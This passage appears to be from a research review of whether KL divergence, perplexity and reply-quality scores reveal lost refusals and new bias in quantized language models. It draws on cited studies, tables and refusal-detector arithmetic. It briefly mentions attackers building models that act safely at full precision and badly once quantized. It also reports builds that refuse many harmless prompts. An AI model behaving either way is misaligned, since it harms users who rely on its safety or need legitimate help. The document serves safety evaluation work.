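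Among near-baseline builds, KL predicts volume (V) much better than direction (f). Its correlation with V was 0.94 for Qwen and 0.55 for Devstral. This is expected if token flips grow as the square root of KL, because more changed tokens should mean more changed answers. Its correlation with f was −0.14 for Qwen and −0.41 for Devstral, and neither was significant. Across all builds, the correlation with f was −0.70 for Qwen and −0.86 for Devstral, because heavy damage mostly changes answers for the worse.

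The link between KL and direction also seems to depend on the task. Among near-baseline Qwen builds, it was strongest on maths problems presented as images, with the model's step-by-step reasoning switched on, where the correlation between KL and f was −0.52. On LiveCodeBench, the correlation was +0.22 and not significant. Nikolić and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that this is because a small error in a maths solution carries through to the answer, whereas many different programs can solve the same coding problem.

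### The same arithmetic for refusals

The study included no safety test, so applying its findings to refusal is an inference. The formula works for any label with two values, but nobody has measured whether KL predicts the number of changed refusals, or how many of those changes are lost refusals and how many are new ones.

In a hypothetical test of 500 harmful prompts, the original refuses 450, or 90%. A build's label differs from the original's on 30 of the 500, a churn of 6%. A changed label is an improvement if the original answered the request and the build refuses it.

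| Refusals lost | Refusals gained | f | Net shift | Build's refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 15 | 0.5 | 0 | 90.0% |
| 27 | 3 | 0.1 | −4.8 points | 85.2% |
| 30 | 0 | 0 | −6.0 points | 84.0% |

For the middle row, the calculation is 30 × (2 × 0.1 − 1) / 500 = −0.048. So two builds with the same number of changed labels can differ by almost five points in refusal rate, and a metric that predicted only that number would score them the same.

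The result in the middle row could occur without any special weakness in safety training. If every prompt had the same 6% chance of changing label, the build would lose 27 of the 450 refusals and gain 3 from the 50 answered requests. Losses and gains would be equal only if answered requests changed label nine times as often as refused ones. On MMLU, Llama 2 70B chat's wrong answers changed only 2.6 times as often as its right ones. A model that refuses most harmful requests will therefore probably lose more refusals than it gains.

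This could make KL more useful for refusal than for benchmark scores. If f were low and about the same for every build, the loss of refusals would be proportional to V, and any metric that ranked builds by V would also rank them by safety. V also limits the loss, because the net shift can't exceed the total number of changes. A build has to change at least 50 labels to lose 10 points of refusal on these 500 prompts, so a metric that reliably showed fewer changes could rule out that loss without any information about their direction.

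Both arguments hold only if KL divergence predicts the number of changed refusals. Nikolić and colleagues showed that it predicts the number of changed benchmark answers, which may depend on different tokens than refusals do.

### Where KL and perplexity work better

Using KL to set a safe limit is less demanding than using it to rank builds. In the experiment with added noise in *Statistically-Lossless Quantization of Large Language Models*, accuracy held as long as KL stayed below 0.01. Above that limit, accuracy was more sensitive in maths and code than in retrieval (finding information in a long text).

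Close to the original, accuracy fell roughly in a straight line as KL rose:

share of accuracy kept ≈ 1 − α × KL

The slope α differs between models, but one quantized build is enough to estimate it. If a build with a KL of 0.03 kept 98% of the original's accuracy, α would be about 0.67, and keeping 99% would require a KL of about 0.015 or less. The method fails if the build used is too badly damaged, and the study advises against using 3-bit builds.

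The study also made real builds whose next-token distributions overlapped with the original's by about 99%, a total variation of about 0.01. On four models, these builds kept at least 99.3% of the original's accuracy, but a closer match did not always mean higher accuracy. A 5.70-bit build of Qwen3-8B kept 99.3%, while a 4.72-bit build made to a looser standard kept 100.3%. Of two 4-bit builds of Llama 3.3 70B, the one with the higher KL (0.0244) kept 99.9% and the one with the lower KL (0.0150) kept 99.5%. Differences this small may be noise, which is consistent with the weak correlations that Nikolić and colleagues found.

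A KL below 0.01 is therefore good evidence that a build has kept its benchmark accuracy. Several builds that Nikolić and colleagues tested kept their quality at several times that value, so the limit is probably cautious, although the two studies calculated KL differently. Neither study tested refusal, so the limit doesn't cover it. Behaviour can also change while accuracy holds. On a set of maths problems, an ordinary 4-bit build of Qwen3-8B was about as accurate as the original but wrote 2.9% more reasoning tokens.

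Perplexity can rank builds well when their changes are mostly losses. *Perplexity Ranks Activation Quantisers but Understates What They Remove* tested methods that round the signals passing between a model's layers. It compared pairs of settings on the same model. In 33 of 34 pairs, the setting that raised perplexity more also lost more accuracy on trivia questions answered from memory.

The volume formula helps explain this success. Under the best 4-bit setting for each model, the four models lost between 139 and 164 correct answers out of 2,000 questions and gained between 44 and 58, so improvements made up only about 20% to 30% of the changes. Under harsher settings, losses outnumbered gains by a factor of 3 to 17. Because losses always outnumbered gains, more changes meant a lower score, and perplexity could rank the settings.

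Perplexity still gave a poor idea of how much the models had lost. At the settings chosen to minimise perplexity, it rose by 6% to 16% while accuracy on these questions fell by 10% to 23%. The losses were concentrated in obscure facts. Of the questions that only one of the four models could answer at full precision, that model lost 43% to 51% at its best 4-bit setting. Of the questions that all four could answer, three of the models lost 6% to 9% and the fourth lost 19%. Perplexity could also understate the gap between two settings that it ranked correctly. Two versions of Qwen3-1.7B had perplexities of 14.2 and 15.0, but the second version's accuracy on trivia questions was 11 percentage points lower. The second version's rounding had deleted many small signals instead of adding something like random noise.

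The damage from these settings was much larger than the differences between typical near-baseline builds, so the 33 correct pairs don't contradict the near-zero correlation for Qwen. Those pairs do show that KL or perplexity can rank builds by refusal only if the changes run consistently in one direction.

Perplexity is less reliable for comparing different models. Singh, Dadwhal and Vedak (2026), in *Saying, Not Knowing*, asked 27 small and medium-sized models, each in several GGUF builds, to define 429 rare words and use them in sentences. In the Q2_K format, perplexity rose by similar amounts for Qwen2.5-7B (44.7%) and Granite-4.0-H-1B (47.6%), but Qwen lost 3.6% of its correct definitions while Granite lost 43.6%.

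Granite could still use the words in sentences almost as often as before. Its Q2_K build wrote that "dirge", a mournful song, was not an English word, but it also wrote "We decided to take a dirge through Europe". Between the original and the build, 179 definitions went from right to wrong and 21 from wrong to right. The formula gives 200 × (2 × 0.105 − 1) / 429, a fall of 37 percentage points. Using two language models as judges gave similar losses, within a few points on average.

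Granite's Q2_K build shows that a model can lose one ability while keeping a closely related one, and that the rise in perplexity does not indicate which is lost. It provides little evidence about ranking builds that are close to the original, because Q2_K is a damaging format for such a small model. Singh and colleagues found no significant loss of definitions in Q4_K_M among models with at least a billion parameters.

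### What researchers have measured on safety itself

No published study appears to measure both KL and refusal across the same set of builds with quantized weights, whether KL is measured on Wikipedia text, harmful prompts or the opening words of a refusal. The evidence on whether KL predicts safety is therefore indirect, though a few studies come close to making this comparison.

In *Safety-Preserving PTQ via Contrastive Alignment Loss*, Wee, Kim and colleagues (2025) compared perplexity with scores on SafetyBench, a multiple-choice test of safety knowledge, for three chat models with weights and activations quantized to 4 bits. Their results for ordinary quantization methods suggest that perplexity and safety are related, although the paper describes them as decoupled. Within each model, perplexity puts 38 of the 40 pairs of methods in the same order as the safety score. Two of the methods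 severely damaged the models, which makes many of those pairs easy to order, but without these methods the two measures still agree on 14 of 15 pairs.

The exception is the paper's own method, designed to preserve safety. It trains the quantized model to match the chat model and move away from the base model, the version before safety training, on the tokens where those two differ most. On Llama 3.1 8B, it scored 60.1 on SafetyBench with a perplexity of 8.41, while the best ordinary method scored only 57.5 despite a slightly better perplexity of 8.29. The mismatch is larger between the unquantized models, where the base model has a better perplexity than the chat model (6.14 against 7.23) but a much lower safety score (50.3 against 62.6). Perplexity tracked safety fairly well when the models differed only in rounding, but not when training had also changed their behaviour.

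This evidence only weakly supports perplexity as a predictor. Even the better ordinary methods raised perplexity by 5% to 28%, so most of these builds are not close to the original. Choosing the safe option in a multiple-choice test also depends on general ability, which fell along with the safety scores. A model may recognise the safe answer and still comply with a harmful request.

*DataShield* (2026) measured KL on harmful requests, but after further training instead of quantization. It trained copies of a safety-trained model on harmless examples that its method had rated as more or less likely to weaken safety. Copies trained on low-risk examples stayed close to the original, while those trained on high-risk examples diverged strongly, particularly in the first few tokens of the reply. This suggests that KL measured at the start of replies to harmful requests can detect a large change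 in a model's safety. It may not be able to distinguish two good 4-bit builds, which is much harder because rounding errors are smaller and nobody selects them for their effect on safety.

*Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* (2026) measures the share of the original's refusals that turn into compliance, which would suit such a comparison. In the example with 500 prompts, this share is 6.0% for the build that loses 27 refusals and 3.3% for the one that loses 15, even though the second build's refusal rate is unchanged. The paper quantized the attention cache (the intermediate results a model stores while generating text), not the weights. *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* covers weight quantization and compares shifts in refusal with those that random noise causes.

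## Can refusal fall while quality metrics stay flat?

Refusal can fall sharply while some quality metrics stay flat or improve, most clearly scores that compare a model's replies with reference answers. Perplexity tracks refusal somewhat better. Many individual refusals can change while perplexity barely moves, but in a comparison of eleven models, the overall refusal rate fell by 10 points or more only where perplexity had risen by at least 25%.

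### Perplexity beside refusal

The perplexity evidence comes from *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization*, which tested eleven chat models with 3.8 to 72 billion parameters. The study rounded the attention cache, not the weights, so the errors entered at a different point than in an ordinary quantized model. The researchers measured perplexity on WikiText-103, which is larger than the Wikipedia dataset usually used. To measure refusal, they gave each model the 520 harmful requests in AdvBench and labeled the replies with the WildGuard classifier. They also counted how often each model refused 250 harmless prompts that sound dangerous, such as questions about killing a computer process.

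In the table, "refusals lost" is the share of the original model's refusals that turned into compliance. The last two columns compare the same model with a 16-bit cache and with the smaller cache.

| Model and cache precision | Perplexity ratio | Refusals lost | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, 4 bits | 1.03 | 15.2% | 63.1% → 61.9% | 7.2% → 6.8% |
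| Yi-1.5-9B, 3 bits | 1.26 | 20.1% | 91.9% → 74.6% | 2.0% → 2.0% |
| Gemma-2-9B, 3 bits | 1.52 | 0.8% | 99.0% → 98.3% | 16.4% → 20.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, 3 bits | 4.81 | 1.7% | 93.1% → 96.3% | 7.6% → 30.4% |
| Phi-3.5-mini, 3 bits | 4.95 | 43.7% | 96.9% → 55.8% | 7.2% → 52.4% |
| DeepSeek-7B, 3 bits | 9.06 | 51.6% | 93.8% → 47.7% | 17.2% → 58.0% |

No perplexity cut-off separates the models that kept their refusals from those that lost them. Gemma-2-9B lost almost no refusals at 1.52, but any cut-off loose enough to accept it would also accept Mistral-7B, at 1.03, and Yi-1.5-9B, which both lost refusals. Perplexity rose by almost the same factor in Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-3.5-mini, but Llama lost 1.7% of its refusals and Phi lost 43.7%.

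Measuring perplexity would have been enough to reject the setting with the worst failure, without testing refusal. With a 4-bit cache, Qwen-2.5-7B refused 10.0% of the harmful requests instead of 99.0%, and its perplexity was about 6,900 times the original's. The model had already broken down at 6 bits, where perplexity rose from 6.52 to 1,803, a factor of about 277. (The paper's text gives the factor as 1,803, which is the perplexity itself.)

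Within a single model, perplexity and lost refusals also tended to rise together. For ten of the eleven models, each step from 8 bits to 4, 3 and 2 raised perplexity, and the share of lost refusals never fell. This is a weak test, since coarser rounding damages nearly everything, but it fits the earlier finding that these metrics are better for comparing versions of one model than for comparing different models.

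### Lost refusals and the refusal rate

The paper's best-known result is that Mistral-7B lost 15.2% of its refusals while perplexity rose by only 3%, but the overall refusal rate hardly changed. The percentages imply that Mistral-7B refused 328 of the 520 requests with a 16-bit cache. With a 4-bit cache, it fulfilled 50 of those 328 but refused 44 that it had previously answered, so the total fell by six, to 322.

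At 3 bits, Yi-1.5-9B lost 96 refusals and gained about six. The share of prompts on which the model switched between refusing and answering was similar for Mistral-7B (18%) and Yi (20%), but the refusal rate fell by about 1 point for Mistral-7B and 17 points for Yi. This is partly because Mistral-7B started with 192 answered requests that it could begin to refuse, while Yi had only 42. Mixtral-8x7B, which also has a fairly low refusal rate, lost 40 refusals at 4 bits and gained 40.

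Whether quantization made Mistral-7B less safe depends on whether safety means refusing the same requests as before or giving no more harmful help in total. The total barely changed, but a company that checked 50 particular requests on the original model and then deployed the quantized version could find that it now fulfils some that the original refused.

Perplexity works fairly well as a rough warning of net changes in the refusal rate. In every tabulated setting where perplexity rose by 20% or less, the refusal rate fell by at most 3.4 points on AdvBench and 5.0 points on HarmBench, a second set of harmful requests. The smallest perplexity rise accompanied by a fall of 10 points or more was 26%, in Yi. However, the 20% limit was not chosen in advance, and it would also have rejected several settings where the refusal rate held up. It also may not apply to rounded weights.

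The last column of the table also shows that Llama-3.1-8B at 3 bits refused 30.4% of harmless requests, four times as many as before quantization. The paper presents the model as resisting damage even as perplexity climbs, because it still refused harmful requests, but this over-refusal is severe and the high perplexity correctly indicated damage. Gemma-2-9B is a better example of a false alarm, since its perplexity rose by half while both of its refusal rates stayed close to the original's.

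Companies that run models for customers often monitor speed instead of perplexity, but speed can look normal even when a model has stopped refusing harmful requests. In speculative decoding, a common technique, a small model drafts several tokens and the large model accepts or rejects them. When run this way with a 3-bit cache, Qwen-2.5-7B accepted 43.4% of the drafted tokens, compared with 38.8% at full precision, and produced 24 tokens a second instead of 25. It refused none of the AdvBench requests in that test, although it had refused 87.5% of them before.

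A milder version of the failure occurs in vLLM, a widely used program for serving models, which can store the cache in 8-bit floating-point formats. Qwen-2.5-7B refused 69 of 100 harmful requests instead of 99 when the cache used the e5m2 format, and 93 when it used the more precise e4m3 format. The paper's perplexity table covers only simulated integer rounding, so it does not show whether perplexity would have signaled these drops in refusal.

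### Reply quality beside refusal

The most direct evidence for quantized weights is Kadadekar's audit of six models from four families, the largest with about seven billion parameters. Each of the audit's 51 rows is one model in one format. Forty are GGUF files at up to seven levels of precision, including the 16-bit versions used as baselines for most of the models. The other eleven are 4-bit builds, five made with AWQ and six with GPTQ.

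The audit scored written replies and did not measure perplexity or KL. BERTScore uses a language model to compare the meaning of a reply with that of a reference answer, while ROUGE-L measures the word sequences they share. A coherence score compares sentence embeddings, which are numerical summaries of meaning. The test prompts cover summarization, question answering, coding, creative writing and classification.

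Nine builds counted as hidden dangers because their refusal fell by at least 10 points while their quality fell by no more than 2. Mistral-7B in Q2_K exceeded the quality-loss limit by 0.12 points, so Kadadekar lists it as a near case.

| Model | Format | Change in BERTScore (points) | Change in refusal (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | GPTQ | +8.49 | −68.18 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | AWQ | +8.27 | −61.82 |
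| Phi-2 | GPTQ | +3.21 | −55.45 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | AWQ | −0.83 | −22.73 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | GPTQ | 0.00 | −20.91 |
| Mistral-7B | AWQ | −1.46 | −15.91 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Q3_K_S | +0.98 | −13.64 |
| Mistral-7B | GPTQ | −0.26 | −12.27 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Q2_K | +2.39 | −12.27 |
| Mistral-7B (near case) | Q2_K | −2.12 | −11.36 |

Every refusal change in the table is a whole number of 220ths, so each rate is probably based on 220 prompts. Elsewhere the paper mentions 100 prompts per build, and the larger number may combine plain harmful requests with jailbreaks. The smallest of the nine losses, 12.27 points, would then be 27 fewer refusals, too many for a few borderline prompts to explain. The losses cannot all come from the judge, however, because the judge's largest change for any GPTQ build was 51 points, and by its labels the Q3_K_S build would not have reached the 10-point threshold.

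The hidden dangers are concentrated in a few formats. They include seven of the eleven AWQ and GPTQ builds. Two more of those builds, both of Qwen2.5-1.5B, lost quality and safety together, so a quality test would have caught them. Among the GGUF files, one Q3_K_S build and one Q2_K build are hidden dangers. None of the 22 files from Q4_K_M up to Q8_0 is, and their refusal rates, as scored by the judge, changed by at most 2.73 percentage points (six of 220 prompts).

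The audit is therefore fairly reassuring for someone choosing a GGUF file at Q5_K_M or above. Kadadekar is more cautious, calling Q5_K_M a "conservative review floor" that still needs testing before use. One of the six Q4_K_M builds failed the audit's wider set of safety checks, though it was not a hidden danger. Six models are also too few to rule out a bad Q5_K_M build of another model.

### What does an eight-point gain mean?

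Rounding a model's weights to 4 bits discards information, so it is unlikely to have improved the replies. The 8-point gain in BERTScore for Llama 3.2 1B more likely reflects a change in their form. For example, a build that drops introductions and disclaimers could produce replies closer to short reference answers while also refusing less often. In that case, the metric did register a large change, but the rule for approving builds treated it as an improvement.

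The rule rejects builds whose quality falls and accepts gains of any size. A stricter rule that required quality to stay within 2 points of the baseline in either direction would flag four of the nine hidden dangers, including the three with the largest refusal losses. The other five would still pass, with refusal losses of 12 to 23 points. These five are better evidence than the flagged four that refusal can fall while quality stays flat.

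A difference in test conditions could also explain the gain. Kadadekar ran the GGUF files through llama.cpp and the AWQ and GPTQ builds through other software. The 16-bit baselines appear to belong to the GGUF series, in which case the comparison for AWQ and GPTQ changes the software as well as the weights. Chat models expect a particular template around each message, and a program that applies it differently can change both the style of the replies and how often the model refuses. Hua, Lotfi and Chen (2026), in *Investigating Social Bias Changes in Quantized Large Language Models*, cite earlier work showing that a missing template can act as a jailbreak.

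Software differences may not fully explain these results. The AWQ and GPTQ builds of Qwen2.5-7B were neither hidden dangers nor near cases, and BERTScore barely changed for the Llama 3.2 3B builds whose refusal fell by over 20 points. Running a 16-bit baseline through the same software as each AWQ and GPTQ build would show how much of the loss comes from rounding. Until then, the GGUF rows are the cleaner evidence, and they contain hidden dangers only at 2 and 3 bits.

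### Do quality and safety move in opposite directions?

Kadadekar also checked, for each model, whether higher-quality builds tended to be safer. For all 36 pairings of a quality measure with a safety measure, the correlation was positive in at least one model and negative in at least one other. BERTScore and ROUGE-L each correlated positively with refusal in three models and negatively in the other three.

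Finding both positive and negative correlations in all 36 pairings is weaker evidence than it sounds. If quality and safety were unrelated, each of the six models would be equally likely to show a positive or negative correlation. All six would have the same sign only about 3% of the time (2 × (1/2)⁶), so about 35 of the 36 pairings would contain both signs. If a real but modest relationship gave each model an 80% chance of a positive correlation, about 74% of pairings would still contain both signs. The pairings also share the same replies, so they are not 36 separate tests.

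The result is consistent with no relationship between these quality scores and refusal, but it does not show that the two are inversely related. If there is no relationship, the scores can't be used to decide whether to skip a safety test, because a build's quality would carry no information about its refusals. The result is weaker evidence about perplexity and KL divergence, which do not score finished replies.

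### Biased answers

Harmlessness covers more than refusal, and two other research groups looked for bias that standard metrics miss. Rath and Maliakkal (2026), in *Quantization Undoes Alignment*, tested three models with 3.8 to 7 billion parameters on 12,148 questions from BBQ, a standard test set about social groups. They used only questions whose text does not contain the answer, so the correct reply is always that there is not enough information. For instance, a passage might mention an older and a younger person, followed by a question about which one is forgetful.

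Each model answered every question five times, with some randomness in the replies. A question counted as newly biased if the original model never gave the stereotyped answer but the quantized version gave it at least once.

| Model | Perplexity rise, 4 bits | Newly biased items, 4 bits | Perplexity rise, 3 bits | Newly biased items, 3 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 2.8% | 5.6% | 10.2% | 17.7% |
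| Qwen2.5-7B | 4.0% | 2.2% | 27.5% | 6.0% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 10.5% | 3.4% | 83.3% | 21.1% |

The paper's abstract says that 2.5% to 5.6% of items became biased at 4 bits while perplexity rose by less than 3%, but its table supports this only for Mistral-7B. At 4 bits, Mistral-7B had the smallest rise in perplexity and the most newly biased items, so perplexity is a poor way to compare models. Within each model, perplexity and the number of newly biased items both rose as precision fell.

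The count of newly biased items includes only questions that moved from a neutral answer to a stereotyped one, although some moved the other way. At 3 bits, these changes did not cancel out. Averaged over the three models, the share of stereotyped answers rose from 17.5% to 24.2%, and the share of correct "unknown" answers fell from 76.4% to 63.1%. At 4 bits, the evidence for hidden bias is mainly the one-directional count.

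Random variation between attempts probably explains little of the change at 3 bits. At 8 bits, where rounding changes a model very little, fewer than 1% of items became biased, which is a rough estimate of the background level. The changes at 3 bits were also consistent, since the paper's averages imply that a newly biased item drew the stereotyped answer in about nine out of ten attempts.

Hua and colleagues studied the opposite problem, in which changes cancel out. They made 50 quantized versions of ten models and tested them on 13 sets of questions about bias. On BBQ and a word-association test, 13% to 14% of responses switched between options or between biased and unbiased even where the total bias score did not change significantly. On a set of longer conversations, the figure was 21%. That may be too high, because a classifier labelled the conversations, and on some of the study's other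 open-ended sets it often reported changes that people did not confirm. For BBQ and word association, the researchers instead read the choices directly from the model's probabilities.

The total could also stay flat while bias rises for some groups of people and falls for others. On BBQ, one 4-bit build of Qwen 2.5 14B gave 14.1% fewer biased responses about short people, while a 4-bit build of Qwen 2.5 0.5B gave 18.6% more about men. These were the largest decrease and increase among many combinations of build and group, so chance may have exaggerated them. Averaged over all the models, the changes were −1.1% for short people and +1.6% for men.

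After the researchers corrected for the number of tests they ran, about 11% of the comparisons showed a significant change in total score. Increases and decreases were about equally common.

### When refusal is the metric that stays flat

Newer and larger models seem to keep this kind of harmlessness well at ordinary precisions. Ferrara (2026), in *QuantiBias*, tested Qwen3.6-27B and Gemma-4-31B by asking them to continue articles that open with a stereotype. At full precision, Qwen challenged, corrected or declined the stereotype in 85.6% of its answers, and Gemma did so in 63.4%. In builds with at least 4.0 bits per weight, neither share fell by more than 1.1 percentage points.

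Two of the builds labelled 3-bit actually stored 4.01 and 4.31 bits per weight. Ferrara tested nothing between 2.79 and 4.01 bits, so the bit width at which the behaviour starts to fail is unknown.

At 2.79 bits, Qwen's share of such answers fell by 24.8 points, while its refusal of plainly harmful requests stayed at 98% or more. Most of that drop came from broken text, since about a quarter of the answers only repeated the opening of the article. Gemma's result at 2.22 bits is more worrying because its answers were still coherent. It challenged the stereotype 27.6 points less often and endorsed it in 45.1% of answers, up from 28.2%, while its refusal of harmful requests fell by only 5.7 points. A second judge put the rise in endorsement at 5 points instead of 17, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

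Refusal can therefore be a poor substitute for other safety tests, just as BERTScore can be a poor substitute for testing refusal. The 2.79-bit Qwen build still refused harmful requests, so someone who tested only refusal would have approved it. Ferrara did not report perplexity or KL, but the build repeated its prompt in a quarter of its answers, so it would probably do badly on most quality tests.

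### Cases where quantization did little harm

Earlier work gives less cause for concern about quantization than the hidden-danger builds do. *Beyond Perplexity* (Xu, Gupta and colleagues, 2024) tested compressed versions of Llama 2 and of Tülu 2, a family of chat models built on it, for toxic text, social bias, truthfulness and bias against dialects, but not for refusal. Two 4-bit methods and one 8-bit method left the models' bias, toxicity and general performance mostly unchanged.

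The paper's warning about relying on perplexity comes mainly from pruning, which removes weights instead of rounding them. As pruning became more severe, perplexity rose steeply while the measured toxicity of some models fell almost to zero. Toxicity fell because these models had stopped producing readable English, which the toxicity classifier marked as harmless. Xu and colleagues found that bias on multiple-choice questions stayed the same or grew under most pruning methods, so the two safety scores did not move together as quality fell.

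Hong and colleagues also reached a mixed conclusion in *Decoding Compressed Trust* (2024), which tested Llama 2 and Vicuna models quantized to 3–8 bits with AWQ and GPTQ. According to *Silent Alarm* (2026), they found that 4-bit quantization sometimes preserved or improved a model's trustworthiness, unlike coarser compression. Their measure of trustworthiness combined several qualities, so an improvement does not mean that the models refused more harmful requests.

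More recent tests have also found small effects from AWQ and GPTQ, the two methods that did badly in Kadadekar's audit. *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* (2026) used English prompts from MultiJail, a set of harmful requests. Gemma-7B's share of safe answers rose by 0.7 percentage points with AWQ and 0.5 with GPTQ. Llama 3.1 8B's share, originally 83.3%, fell by 2.6 points with AWQ and 4.6 with GPTQ. The unquantized Llama's results had a standard deviation of 3.3 points, so the AWQ change could easily be noise.

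*How Quantization Shapes Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) reports similarly modest changes in bias for four models on BBQ questions that do contain the answer. With 4-bit AWQ or GPTQ weights, the bias score moved by at most 2.6 points, and no change was statistically significant. The only two significant changes were reductions in bias, both from a method that also quantizes activations.

Several things could explain the difference from Kadadekar's AWQ and GPTQ results. The largest losses in the audit occurred in models with one to three billion parameters, while these studies mostly used models with seven or eight billion. But Mistral-7B's refusal rate still fell by 12 to 16 points in the audit, so size alone doesn't fully explain the difference. The prompts, the software and the way the researchers labelled replies also differed.

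All of these builds came from people trying to preserve the original model's behaviour. *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* notes that an attacker can also prepare a model that behaves well at full precision and badly once quantized, in which case good results for the original are not evidence that the build is safe.

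## How much of the measured safety loss is measurement error?

When a quality metric seems to miss a safety loss, the loss may be a measurement error. Refusal rates come from keyword lists, classifiers or language-model judges, all of which mislabel some replies. Quantization can change the wording of a refusal while the model still refuses, and a detector that depends on the wording may then record a loss. Some of the losses in the 51-row audit shrink or disappear when a different detector labels the same replies.

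### When errors create a loss

Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models*, set out the arithmetic. Let r be the true refusal rate. A detector's sensitivity, s, is the share of real refusals that it labels as refusals. Its specificity, c, is the share of all other replies that it correctly labels as something else. The measured rate is then

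measured rate = s r + (1 − c)(1 − r)

With 1 for the original and 2 for the build, the measured rate changes by

(s₁ + c₁ − 1)(r₂ − r₁) + (s₂ − s₁) r₂ − (c₂ − c₁)(1 − r₂)

The first term is the true change multiplied by a number that is at most 1, and is positive if the detector is better than chance. The other two terms are zero if the detector is equally accurate on the original model and the quantized build. In that case, the measured change can be smaller than the true change, but it can't have the opposite sign or appear when there was no true change. If the detector's accuracy differs between the two models, both of those errors are possible.

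These examples assume that the detector never mistakes another reply for a refusal (c = 1):

| | True refusal rate | Sensitivity | Measured refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal error shrinks a loss | 80% → 70% | 0.9 → 0.9 | 72% → 63% |
| Changing error creates a loss | 80% → 80% | 0.9 → 0.8 | 72% → 64% |
| Changing error reverses a loss | 80% → 75% | 0.8 → 0.9 | 64% → 67.5% |

In the second row, the model refuses exactly as often as before. A detector that searches for "I cannot" could produce this result if the quantized model more often used different wording to refuse.

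Even if a judge is equally error-prone on the original model and the quantized version, its errors inflate the number of prompts that appear to change label. If it mislabels a random 5% of replies, independently for each version, about 9.5% of prompts would appear to change label (2 × 0.05 × 0.95) even if no decision changed, while the measured refusal rates would still match on average. Counting refusal flips therefore requires a more accurate judge than comparing refusal rates. This matters for results such as Mistral-7B's with a 4-bit cache, where 50 lost refusals and 44 new ones nearly cancelled out.

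### Checking detectors against people

Abbas and colleagues tested eight chat models with 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters on the 520 AdvBench requests. They ran each model at 16-bit, 8-bit and 4-bit (NF4) precision with the same software. Two people labelled 100 of the replies without seeing which model or precision had produced them.

The study's original keyword detector, which searched the first 200 characters of each reply for 30 phrases, found only 33% of the refusals identified by these labels. This figure exaggerates the problem because the researchers deliberately included 20 replies of two kinds they knew the detector missed. In some, the model wrote "can't" with a curly apostrophe, while the detector's list used a straight one. In others, the refusal came after a long preamble. The detector found 60% of the remaining refusals. A corrected version, which handles both apostrophes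 and searches the whole reply, found 80% of the refusals in the full sample.

The human labels are also an imperfect standard. Before the annotators resolved their disagreements, their Cohen's kappa was 0.38 across four categories and 0.43 for refusal versus everything else. A kappa of 0 means chance agreement, and 1 means perfect agreement.

To estimate the true rates, Abbas and colleagues sorted all the AdvBench replies into four groups by whether the corrected detector found a refusal and whether a classifier, Llama Guard 3, found harm. They calculated the shares of refusals and of harmful replies among the hand-labelled examples in each group, then multiplied those shares by the group's size at each precision.

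| Averaged over eight models | 16 bits | 4 bits | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal, corrected keywords | 58.0% | 53.3% | −4.7 |
| Refusal, WildGuard classifier | 59.2% | 55.0% | −4.2 |
| Refusal, calibrated to human labels | 63.6% | 60.0% | −3.6 |
| Harmful compliance, calibrated to human labels | 28.0% | 30.6% | +2.6 |

The refusal rate measured by the keyword detector fell by 4.7 points. About 2.6 of those points became harmful compliance, 1.0 became replies that neither refused nor gave harmful help, and 1.1 were refusals that the detector missed. When the researchers used WildGuard instead of Llama Guard to sort the replies, harmful compliance rose by 3.0 points.

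The calibration assumes that, within each group, people would label the same share of replies as harmful compliance at 16 bits and at 4 bits. If the 4-bit builds refused in a new style that both detectors missed, the estimate would count those refusals as losses. The estimated rise in harmful compliance would vanish if that share were 2.6 points lower at 4 bits in every group, and would double if it were 2.6 points higher. The 51 hand-labelled replies at those two precisions only narrow the difference to between −23 and +31 points. One hundred labels are enough to show that the detectors make mistakes, but too few to show whether those mistakes differ on quantized models.

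There are also large differences between models that the averages don't show. Non-refusal rose significantly at 4 bits in four of the eight models, as measured by the corrected keyword detector: by 18.5 points in SmolLM2-1.7B, 9.8 in SmolLM2-360M, 6.2 in Gemma-3-1B and 4.0 in SmolLM2-135M. It changed by at most 1.2 points in the other four. SmolLM2-1.7B alone accounts for about half of the average loss. WildGuard found a significant rise in harmful replies in the same four models, so the direction of these changes doesn't depend on the keyword list. The 64-token limit on replies doesn't explain the largest loss either, because SmolLM2-1.7B lost 18.8 points at both 64 and 256 tokens in a rerun.

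Average over-refusal on 250 harmless prompts barely changed, from 18.6% to 19.1%, but the rate rose by 22.4 percentage points in Qwen2.5-0.5B and fell by 15.2 points in Qwen2.5-1.5B. These figures come from WildGuard alone, and only eight replies had human labels to check it against.

Bias test results similarly depend on how the test scores multiple-choice questions. One method compares the probability of each answer's text. Another lists the answers as A, B and C and takes the most probable letter. On BBQ questions whose text does not contain the answer, the unquantized Llama-3.2-1B chose "unknown" 0.6% of the time by the first method and 47.8% by the second. NF4 also changed how often each of the eight models picked the first option listed, by up to 11 points, which a lettered test can record as a change in bias. Across 64 comparisons on bias, hallucination and science questions, the changes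 measured by the two methods had a correlation of only 0.10. If random noise were the only reason the methods disagreed, the correlation could have been about 0.77.

### A loss that was mostly wording

In *When Keywords Drop but Classifiers Hold*, Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found a large drop in measured refusals that came almost entirely from a change in wording. They compressed the attention cache by discarding most of it instead of rounding it. They gave Qwen2.5-3B 200 harmful requests, each after 2,048 tokens of harmless filler. The model answered each request twice, once with the full cache and once with only the first four positions and the last 30%.

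With the smaller cache, the refusal rate measured by keyword matching fell from 98.0% to 80.5%. When measured by a HarmBench classifier, which checks whether a reply carries out the harmful request, the rate was 99.0% before and 99.5% after. A third judge also showed no drop, and accuracy on a small set of maths questions stayed at 50%. A human annotator reviewed the 56 replies where the keyword list and the classifier disagreed, and agreed with the classifier on 53. Most of these replies declined to help without using a stock phrase.

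The effect disappeared without the filler, and also with a compression method that chooses which positions to keep by how much attention they receive. It was much larger in Llama-3.2-3B with 4-bit weights, where the keyword refusal rate fell from 96% to 39% while the classifier's rate stayed at 100%.

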